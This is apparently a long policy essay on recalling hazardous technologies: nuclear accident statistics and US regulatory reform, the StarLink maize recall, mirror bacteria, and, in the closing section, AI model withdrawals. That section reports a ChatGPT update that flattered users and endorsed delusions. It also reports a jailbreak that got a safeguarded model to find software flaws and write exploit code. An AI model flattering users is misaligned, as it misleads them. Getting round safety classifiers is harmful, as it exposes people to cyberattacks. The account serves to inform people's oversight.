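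The same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn other operators. The company had still not warned them when the accident happened.

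The operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had disabled some safety systems and let the reactor fall to very low power, where its design made it unstable because the chain reaction sped up as water boiled into steam. The control rods had graphite tips, which briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core as the rods entered during the emergency shutdown. Soviet designers had assumed that a shutdown would always reduce the power, but tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed this effect in 1983. The reactor, which had no Western-style containment building, exploded and burned for about ten days.

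At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake of March 11, 2011 cut the plant off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site, which its owner, TEPCO, had protected against waves of about 6 metres. The water flooded generators and electrical panels, and over the next few days the fuel in all three reactors melted. The plant had several generators, but one flood could reach nearly all of them. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but the company ordered more studies instead of building defences.

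| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores melted or destroyed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Caesium-137 released | Practically none | About 26 kg | About 2 to 6 kg |
| People who left their homes | About 144,000, mostly for a few days | About 116,000 in 1986 and 220,000 later | About 150,000 |
| Estimated deaths from radiation | None, or about one | About 30 within months, and 4,000 to 60,000 eventually | Too few to detect, or about 130 |
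| Cost | About $1 billion for the clean-up | $235 billion over 30 years for Belarus alone, by its government's estimate | ¥21.5 trillion (about $190 billion) by the government's 2016 estimate, and up to about ¥80 trillion by a private one |

The estimates for Chernobyl differ so much mainly because they cover different populations. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die of the radiation. Cardis and colleagues (2006) estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe, and a report for Green members of the European Parliament estimated 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide. Nobody can check the larger figures by counting deaths, because the extra cancers would be too few to detect among hundreds of millions of ordinary ones. Researchers calculate these figures with the linear no-threshold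 model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, even at very small doses.

The evacuation at Fukushima probably killed far more people than the radiation did. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to hardships after the disaster. Most of those who died were old, and many had left homes or hospitals near the plant.

### Meltdowns per reactor-year

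The world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years by 2026. The observed rate of core damage depends on what counts as one event.

| What counts as one event | Events | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An accident that melted a core at a large commercial plant | 3 | 1 in about 6,700 reactor-years |
| A reactor that lost its core in one of those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Any power reactor in which fuel melted, including early and experimental ones | About 10 | 1 in about 2,000 |

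Core damage frequency is measured per reactor, so the natural comparison is with the count of five. But the three meltdowns at Fukushima had the same cause, and a statistical test that treated them as independent would overstate the evidence. The count of ten includes partial melting at plants that have little in common with modern reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

If every reactor had exactly met the NRC's working limit of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be two, and three or more would happen by chance about a third of the time. Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 implies one accident, and three or more would then happen about 8% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the target for new American designs, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900. The record is therefore too short to refute Rasmussen's estimate, but it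 is very unlikely that the reactors run so far were, on average, as safe as the new designs are supposed to be.

Rasmussen's estimate also covered only American reactors. They have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one such accident, and by his figures the chance of at least one in that time was about 22%.

### A study of 174 accidents

Three accidents are too few to show how losses are distributed, so Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, also collected smaller ones. They searched English-language reports, articles and official filings for unintended events at nuclear facilities that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. The search also covered mines, fuel factories and transport. Their 174 events run from 1946 to 2014. The cost of each includes destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost electricity, fines and legal claims, plus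 $6 million for every death.

Most of the analysis covers only events that cost more than $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported. The rate of these larger events fell from the 1970s and dropped sharply after Chernobyl, to about 0.002 or 0.003 per reactor per year, or roughly one a year worldwide. Most of them do not damage a reactor core, so their rate cannot be compared with the predictions of risk assessments.

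The size of the losses changed after Three Mile Island. The median fell from $283 million for events before 1980 to $77 million for later ones, but the largest losses became much larger. For the later events, the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars, given that it exceeds 20 million, is approximately

(20 / x)^0.55

By this formula, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Larger accidents therefore add more to the average loss than smaller ones, and without an upper limit on damage the average would be infinite. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage in the data. It cost about $166 billion, roughly ten times what the American insurance scheme could pay.

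Wheatley and colleagues calculated from these estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10. They acknowledge "tremendous estimation uncertainty". In the version they published in 2017, they changed the 50-year figure for a Fukushima-sized accident to a range of 60 to 150 years. They also ranked Chernobyl as more costly than Fukushima, although their 2015 estimate for Chernobyl had been less than a fifth of the one for Fukushima. The forecast deserves little trust because it depends on the costs of the two largest accidents, and the estimate for one of them changed this much between drafts.

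The dataset has other weaknesses. The search was in English, so it probably missed many events in Russia and Asia. Counting evacuation and lost electricity as damage makes an accident look worse if the government reacts strongly, whether or not the reaction was sensible. Some nuclear experts object to pooling the events at all, because reactors differ and operators changed equipment and training after each major accident. The study defends pooling on the grounds that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers learn from accidents too.

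A further claim is that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", events too extreme to fit even a heavy-tailed pattern. The proposed explanation is that an accident becomes uncontrollable past a certain point. The evidence for dragon kings is thin. The test on radiation releases used 15 events, four of which stood apart, and one of the four was Three Mile Island, where the escaped gases did little harm. The test on damage was not statistically significant by the usual standard. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), by two of the same researchers, reaches the same conclusion, but it uses the same data and notes that its tests are weak there. The heavy tail itself is much better established, since it requires only that a few accidents account for most of the losses.

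### Deaths from closing reactors

After Fukushima, Germany closed almost half of its reactors at once, and Japan's stopped one after another until none was running. Both countries avoided some risk of accidents, but they had to replace the lost electricity, mostly with fossil fuels. If prevention makes nuclear power scarce, it may kill more people through air pollution and high electricity prices than it saves from radiation.

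Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied the effect of higher electricity prices in Japan. Imported fuel had raised prices by as much as 38% in some regions, with larger increases in regions that had depended more on nuclear power. The researchers used these differences to estimate how much households cut their consumption and whether cold weather killed more people where prices had risen more. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which contain 28% of Japan's population.

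The 2019 paper concludes that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident. This is clearly true if only radiation deaths count, but the estimated 1,280 deaths from the shutdown do not obviously exceed the accident's toll once evacuation deaths are included. The conclusion then depends on extending the estimate to the rest of the country. Scaling by population would give about 4,600 deaths, but people in small towns may heat their homes differently. The abstract of the later, published version omits the comparison. Neither version's estimate includes deaths from the additional air pollution.

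Air pollution caused most of the harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the nuclear electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's estimate of 1,100 such deaths a year. Four years at that rate would cause about as many deaths as the Chernobyl Forum estimated among the people most exposed to that accident's radiation.

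In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

Even Wheatley and colleagues' pessimistic figures on nuclear power support that conclusion. They estimate that accidents would cost an average of $1.5 billion a year worldwide if none could cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion, or $14 million per reactor, if the worst could cost ten times as much. On the higher estimate, closing ten average reactors would avoid losses of about $140 million a year, less than a twentieth of the lowest estimate of the German phase-out's cost.

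A large enough accident could reverse this result. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that making New York or Zurich uninhabitable might cost tens of trillions of dollars. Closing ten reactors to prevent a $20 trillion accident would be justified only if each reactor had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of causing one each year. At a reactor that just met the NRC's limit, about one in six core-damage accidents would have to cause a loss that large, which is more than a hundred times Fukushima's. Nothing in the record suggests that such losses are that common.

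Defenders of licensing can accept all this and reply that Germany made a different kind of decision. It closed reactors that were already licensed and whose owners had already paid most of their lifetime costs, so it gave up cheap electricity immediately. Requiring a higher sea wall to avoid an accident also costs money, but the plant keeps running afterwards. Defenders can add that coal plants caused most of the deaths, and that Germany could have reduced those deaths by closing coal plants first. These replies work less well for Japan, where many reactors stayed shut partly because they could not restart until they met a new regulator's stricter rules. A safety rule can have the same effect as a closure if plants must stop while they comply.

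Prevention does not have to cost so much. TEPCO could have moved some generators uphill and sealed the rooms that held its electrical panels for a tiny fraction of what the accident cost. No reactors in either country would then have closed for fear of another accident.

### Regulation and the cost of building

Safety rules can also cause deaths without closing any reactors, if they make new ones so expensive that utilities build coal plants instead. The cost of building reactors in the United States rose steeply from the late 1960s, but researchers disagree about how much of the increase regulation caused.

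Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose severalfold among reactors finished before Three Mile Island, and kept rising for those under construction at the time. Costs rose much more slowly in France and fell in South Korea. All these countries required licences, so licensing alone does not make reactors unaffordable. American rules may still have been unusually costly, particularly when they changed during construction.

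Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) replied that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. Interest is a large expense when a project runs late, so overnight costs omit much of the expense of delays. They also questioned the Korean figures, which came from the industry and had not been audited by outsiders.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the cost of building American nuclear plants by component. Later plants of a standard design cost more than the first ones. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising labour, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that rise. Workers at recent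 plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

These results are evidence against the view that regulators simply forced builders to buy more steel and concrete. Regulation could still have raised costs indirectly, because an inspection can leave a crew idle and a rule change can make it redo a wall, and both appear in the accounts as poor productivity. Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the cost increase in the United States, but nobody has measured its indirect effects well.

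### American reforms since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to revise its rules completely. Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, gives the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. The White House's same-day summary, *Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), also lists a 12-month limit for decisions on keeping an existing reactor running and an 18-month deadline, in late November 2026, for finishing the new rules.

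The NRC has met only part of that timetable. The planned dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which tracks the agency's announcements.

| Rule | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 53, a new licensing route | Final since March 2026 |
| Use of test data from government and military reactors | Final since October 2026 |
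| Faster hearings when someone contests a licence | Final, for cases announced from December 3, 2026 |
| Narrower role for the independent safety committee | Due to take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections |
| Radiation protection | Proposed in July 2026, with a final rule planned for February 17, 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed in July 2026, with a final rule planned for February 26, 2027 |

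Part 53 originated in a 2019 law, not in Trump's order. The older rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to seek exemptions from requirements that made no sense for them. *Navigating nuclear what Part 53 previews for future rulemakings* (Campbell, 2026) describes Part 53 as a voluntary alternative based on estimates of risk and on plant performance. This makes licensing more flexible, but it also gives more weight to calculated probabilities, which are least reliable for designs with little operating history.

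Supporters argue that the old system nearly stopped construction. American Action Forum's *New NRC nuclear reactor licensing rule overview and implications* (2026) claims that only two reactors became operational in nearly 40 years. That count omits several reactors that started up in that period on older construction permits, including Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee in 2016. The two it presumably means, at Vogtle, show how little a faster review can achieve alone. Their owners applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, but the first reactor did not enter service until 2023. An 18-month review would have saved about two and a half of the fifteen years between application and service.

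The radiation proposal has caused the sharpest dispute. Plants must currently keep doses below fixed limits and "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The order directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency kept the model because it found no scientific support for a dose below which radiation is completely safe. It still proposed to drop ALARA and require stronger precautions as doses approach the limits.

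Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the proposed change to the radiation rule would make the rules clearer without "lowering the bar on our safety standards", according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that workers and the public could receive higher doses just to save the industry money. KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* reports that the industry says plants will still keep doses low, and that the NRC says work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

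Lyman's objection follows from the model that the NRC has kept. If every dose does some harm, allowing doses to rise towards the public limit does more harm. That limit is 100 millirem a year, and by the usual estimate a dose of that size carries about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Neither side has shown how much builders would save, so it is unclear whether the saving is worth the added risk. ALARA has little to do with preventing a meltdown because it governs routine exposure.

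The reforms that could affect the chance of a severe accident are those that reduce independent checking. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently reviews licence applications, will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It will no longer automatically review licence renewals, and it will lose its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman supports the change, and experts' time is probably better spent on a new design than on a routine renewal. But the valves that stuck and the generators that flooded in past accidents were not novel technology, and the savings are small, at less than $400,000 a year.

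The NRC now allows applicants to reuse data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have tested, though it promises to keep judging the safety of each design for itself. Opponents of that rule, including Oregon's energy department, fear that the reviews will become less independent. The NRC is also losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more jobs, and that Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people. Because the order sets a deadline for a decision without requiring approval, reviewers who run out of time can still refuse a licence, but they need enough experience to recognise when they should.

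## Mirror bacteria: a technology that could not be recalled

Recalls get harder when a product can reproduce. There are never more dehumidifiers or airliners in use than their makers built, but one maize seed grows into a plant that bears hundreds more. American regulators faced this problem in 2000, when StarLink, a genetically engineered maize, turned up in human food.

### StarLink maize

StarLink maize carried a bacterial gene for Cry9C, a protein that kills insect larvae. In May 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) licensed StarLink for animal feed, industrial use and seed production. The EPA did not license it for food because Cry9C shared several properties with known food allergens, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The licence therefore depended on farmers and grain dealers keeping StarLink apart from other maize.

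They failed, and the Federation of American Scientists' *StarLink Corn* attributes the failure to the biology of the plant and the way Americans handle grain. Wind carries maize pollen into neighbouring fields, and grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms. In 2000 farmers planted StarLink on about 350,000 acres, less than half a percent of the country's maize land. That September, traces of it appeared in Kraft Foods taco shells, which led to a recall. *The StarLink Situation*, by Harl, Ginder and colleagues, dates a second recall, of Safeway taco shells, to October 11. The next day Aventis, which had developed StarLink, asked the EPA to cancel the corn's registration, which ended legal planting. Food companies recalled hundreds of products.

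The government also had to protect the next harvest. Cry9C had got into seed from companies not licensed to sell StarLink, and any contaminated bag could have started the problem again. The Department of Agriculture offered to buy such seed from small companies before the spring planting. USDA's *US Govt to buy back GE Starlink corn* (2001) put the cost at $15 million to $20 million, which excludes the food recalls, the fall in exports and farmers' losses. One farmer told CBS News' *The Starlink Nightmare* that he had lost $10,000 to $15,000 without planting any StarLink, because the unwanted maize flooded the animal-feed market and lowered the price.

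Aventis (2000) allowed four years for StarLink maize to clear the food supply, which was about right. American mills last had a verified positive test in 2003, and the testing programme ended in 2010, according to a University of Hawaii bulletin. The CDC investigated reports of people falling ill after eating maize products, but according to the bulletin, nobody has documented an allergic reaction to the Cry9C protein. In a case study of the affair, Michael Taylor still considered it unresolved whether the protein was a human allergen.

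This recall worked because maize cannot scatter its own seed and most American growers buy new hybrid seed every year, so a variety that nobody sells soon dies out. Regulators would not have this control over a microbe that could live and spread without people.

### Bacteria made of mirror-image molecules

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. No such organism exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

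On its own, a mirror bacterium should function just like an ordinary one, but it would interact differently with other life. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a reversed shape may fit an immune receptor as badly as a left hand fits a right glove. The same mismatch would protect the bacterium from the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and perhaps from many of the organisms that eat them.

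Some biologists once considered mirror life's incompatibility with normal life a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed it as a sealed-off system that would neither affect other organisms nor catch their diseases. A group writing in *Science* had already warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* recalls. Both groups expected mirror organisms to resist natural attack, but organisms with that resistance would be contained only if they also could not grow outside the laboratory.

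### The warning of December 2024

Church was one of 38 scientists who published a much fuller warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. Immune defences normally clear them. If those defences failed to recognise a mirror bacterium, it might multiply and kill its host, even without the special adaptations that most disease-causing bacteria need. It could do this in many species, because animals and plants also rely on molecular shape to detect microbes. Infected animals would carry it to new places, and in soil and water it would have few enemies.

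The scientists say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Experiments support part of this argument. For example, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that the immune system uses to recognise an invader, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. The scientists are inferring from proteins to a whole organism, and then to ecosystems.

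Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and claim only that widespread harm is plausible, without giving a probability of disaster. The technical report is just as tentative, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the report.

Most of the scientists were sceptical at first, and some were giving up a goal of their own. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass say they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. Their change of mind is a reason to take the warning seriously, because they had more to lose from it than most people, but it does not make the biology more certain.

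"Confronting risks of mirror life" proposes that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Funders would refuse to support such work, and governments would restrict some of the steps leading up to it. There is time to arrange this, since two of the signatories, writing for Think Global Health, put the creation of mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away.

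### Could they find food and spread?

A mirror bacterium might starve, because most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that bodies and many natural environments contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* accepts that a mirror bacterium would start at a metabolic disadvantage. The danger depends on whether that disadvantage would outweigh the benefit of having few enemies, which could differ between a bloodstream and a pond.

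Experts at a British government roundtable in January 2025 raised a different doubt, that a mirror bacterium might be as bad at attacking the body as the body is at attacking it, because the mismatch could stop it from, for instance, invading cells. According to *Mirror life* (2025), from the UK Government Office for Science, nobody knows how these two effects would balance. But the experts also thought that a mirror bacterium might act like a cancer, doing harm just by taking up oxygen, nutrients and space. *Microbial Primer* makes the stronger claim that a bacterium without toxins would still be extremely dangerous if the immune system could not clear it.

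The ecological predictions are the least certain. At a workshop in Washington in September 2025, scientists disagreed about how mirror cells would fare against natural ones. Several speakers in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) pointed out that biologists mostly study organisms that survived, while the fossil record is full of species that died out. A newly made microbe might well die out too, as most new arrivals in an ecosystem do. This is a fair reason to doubt that any one escape would lead to disaster, but it is less reassuring about repeated escapes or a strain that someone had deliberately made hardier.

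Researchers could settle some of this safely by exposing animals or lab-grown tissue to individual mirror molecules and measuring the immune response, without making anything that reproduces. But they could not run the equivalent of a drug trial. A firm can give a new medicine to 500 people and stop if they fall ill, whereas a trial release of mirror bacteria might be impossible to stop. So researchers may never get the "compelling evidence" that Adamala and colleagues ask for, even if mirror bacteria are harmless, and the proposal could amount to a permanent ban.

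### What a ban would cost

Whether a permanent ban would be a serious loss depends mostly on medicine. The body is slow to break down mirror molecules and often fails to react to them, so a drug made from them could last longer. The same properties would make mirror bacteria dangerous. The British roundtable warned that a ban on all mirror-life research could end work on such drugs. It also suggested a narrower safeguard, a limit on the length of mirror DNA, but this would hamper people who want to use the DNA to store data.

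Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules. The dispute is therefore about mirror bacteria, which could be used to produce mirror drugs. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that chemical methods could make enough of these molecules without bacteria. The British experts were less confident, since chemists cannot yet produce some promising ones at scale. At a symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a Japanese researcher argued that mirror life would greatly speed up the development of new drugs and materials. Gregory Kaebnick and colleagues at the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, also prefer a more graduated approach rather than a ban, so that the benefits can be pursued while avoiding the harms.

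Peltzman's criticism of drug regulation partly applies here, because a ban on mirror bacteria could also keep a useful drug from patients. But chemists may find another way to make the drug, while nobody has suggested a way to remove mirror bacteria from the world's soil. If there were one chance in a thousand that creating them would eventually kill 1% of humanity, the expected loss would be about 80,000 lives. Someone could make a similar calculation against almost any research by imagining a bad enough outcome, but this one deserves more weight because the proposed mechanism is specific and partly tested, and because mirror bacteria seem to offer little that chemistry could not.

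### Reviews and decisions in 2025 and 2026

The warning led to meetings in 2025 at Asilomar in California and the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and support for safeguards grew, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). According to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, and several philanthropic funders said they would not pay for such work. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international "red lines" well before the technology becomes feasible.

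These endorsements are less independent than they may appear. The WHO's account draws heavily on the *Science* article. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity whose advisory committee consists of eleven of the article's authors, asked for the Washington workshop. It also supports an international working group that, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, is preparing recommendations for governments. The British roundtable and the Washington workshop gave more attention to the doubts, but both included scientists who had signed the warning.

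The United States has gone further than recommendations. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) reports that a federal policy released on July 28, 2026 prohibits government funding for seven categories of dangerous research on biological agents, and that a footnote extends this to the "creation of mirror organisms". Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not make it illegal to create a mirror organism with private money. The government wants to cover private research too, but Congress would have to pass a law. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), no government has yet banned mirror-life research by law.

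The wider policy also shows that a ban can halt research nobody considers catastrophic. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, will stay suspended. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy's vague wording could make it too strict or too lax.

A national ban would also leave other countries free to go ahead. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States to work with China in particular, and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so. They fear that secrecy or rival alliances could start the competition that a ban is meant to prevent.

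### Why a recall would fail

The recall of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine, retrieved 97.6% of it, leaving only 2.4% that could still hurt anyone. If a clean-up destroyed 97.6% of a growing population of bacteria, the survivors would need fewer than six doublings to restore it to its old size, which would take less than a week at one doubling a day. A correction rate calculated on the day of the clean-up would not indicate how much harm the recall had prevented, because the number of bacteria is not fixed.

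People could eradicate mirror bacteria only by destroying them faster than they reproduced, everywhere they lived. Health workers eradicated smallpox, but that virus infected only humans, and a vaccine already existed. Mirror bacteria might live in many species as well as in soil and water. A few existing antibiotics would probably work against them in a patient, but nobody can treat a forest or an ocean with antibiotics. Anyone who has the published parameters of an AI model can also make more copies of it, but mirror bacteria would multiply without human help.

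Early detection would also be difficult. The British roundtable concluded that current systems for detecting biological threats would miss mirror life because they recognise only molecules of natural handedness. Liability would help little, since any laboratory that started a global outbreak would be unable to pay the damages, and the courts might no longer be working.

Letting scientists create mirror bacteria under strict containment would be riskier than a ban, because even high-security laboratories have accidents. If the chance of an escape were 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year, one laboratory working for 30 years would have about a 3% chance of at least one escape, and twenty such laboratories would have about a 45% chance. Scientists could engineer the bacteria to die outside the laboratory, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard. Adamala and colleagues warn that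 other people could remove it or repeat the work without it.

Regulators can inspect a finished nuclear plant before its owner loads the fuel. With mirror bacteria, there would be no safe interval for inspection, because the first cell able to grow and divide could be enough to start an outbreak. Kalra and colleagues therefore argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists. Governments would have to decide whether to let anyone create it, because a licence to release it would come too late.

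## AI models: the Claude Fable 5 withdrawal and its limits

An AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. How easily anyone can withdraw a faulty model depends on who has a copy of the weights. ChatGPT and many of its rivals are hosted models, which run on computers that the developer controls or contracts for. The developer can replace a hosted model for everybody at once, or switch it off. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer later decides.

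A hosted model is therefore easier to recall than a dehumidifier, but an open-weight model is harder to recall than StarLink maize. The maize died out once farmers could no longer buy the seed, whereas downloaded copies of a model still work after its developer stops distributing it.

### An update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it reached all users by the next day. The update made the model far too agreeable. Users reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

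According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched the feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

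The episode lasted about five days, whereas Gree's customers waited almost fourteen months just for a warning. ChatGPT's users did not have to read a notice, check a model number or return anything, so the correction rate was effectively 100%.

The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

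OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's flattery. Automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when the measurements were favourable.

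Correction worked here because flattery is easy to notice and millions of people saw it. If an update had made the model's medical advice slightly worse, users might have taken as long to notice as doctors took with Vioxx. Restoring the old model also did not help anyone who had already acted on the new one's encouragement, and OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect mental health or lead to risky decisions.

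### Three days on the market

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a different kind of case because the government ordered it and the worry was deliberate misuse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public.

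Anthropic had split the release because it judged Mythos 5 to be better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had the same abilities but stronger safeguards, so its safety depended on how well those safeguards resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of protection. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and analysed patterns of use for signs of misuse. It also ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would usually reach something innocuous.

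Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Agencies within the Department of Commerce had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days earlier, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

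Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials, and he reportedly also raised broader concerns about powerful models.

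At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Anthropic now needed permission before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to a person close to the company, it had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody that day, three days after releasing them.

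### The argument over the order

Anthropic objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It adds that if models were recalled for narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release a new one, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

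Its main factual claim was that weaker models could do the same things. In later tests, Anthropic found that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

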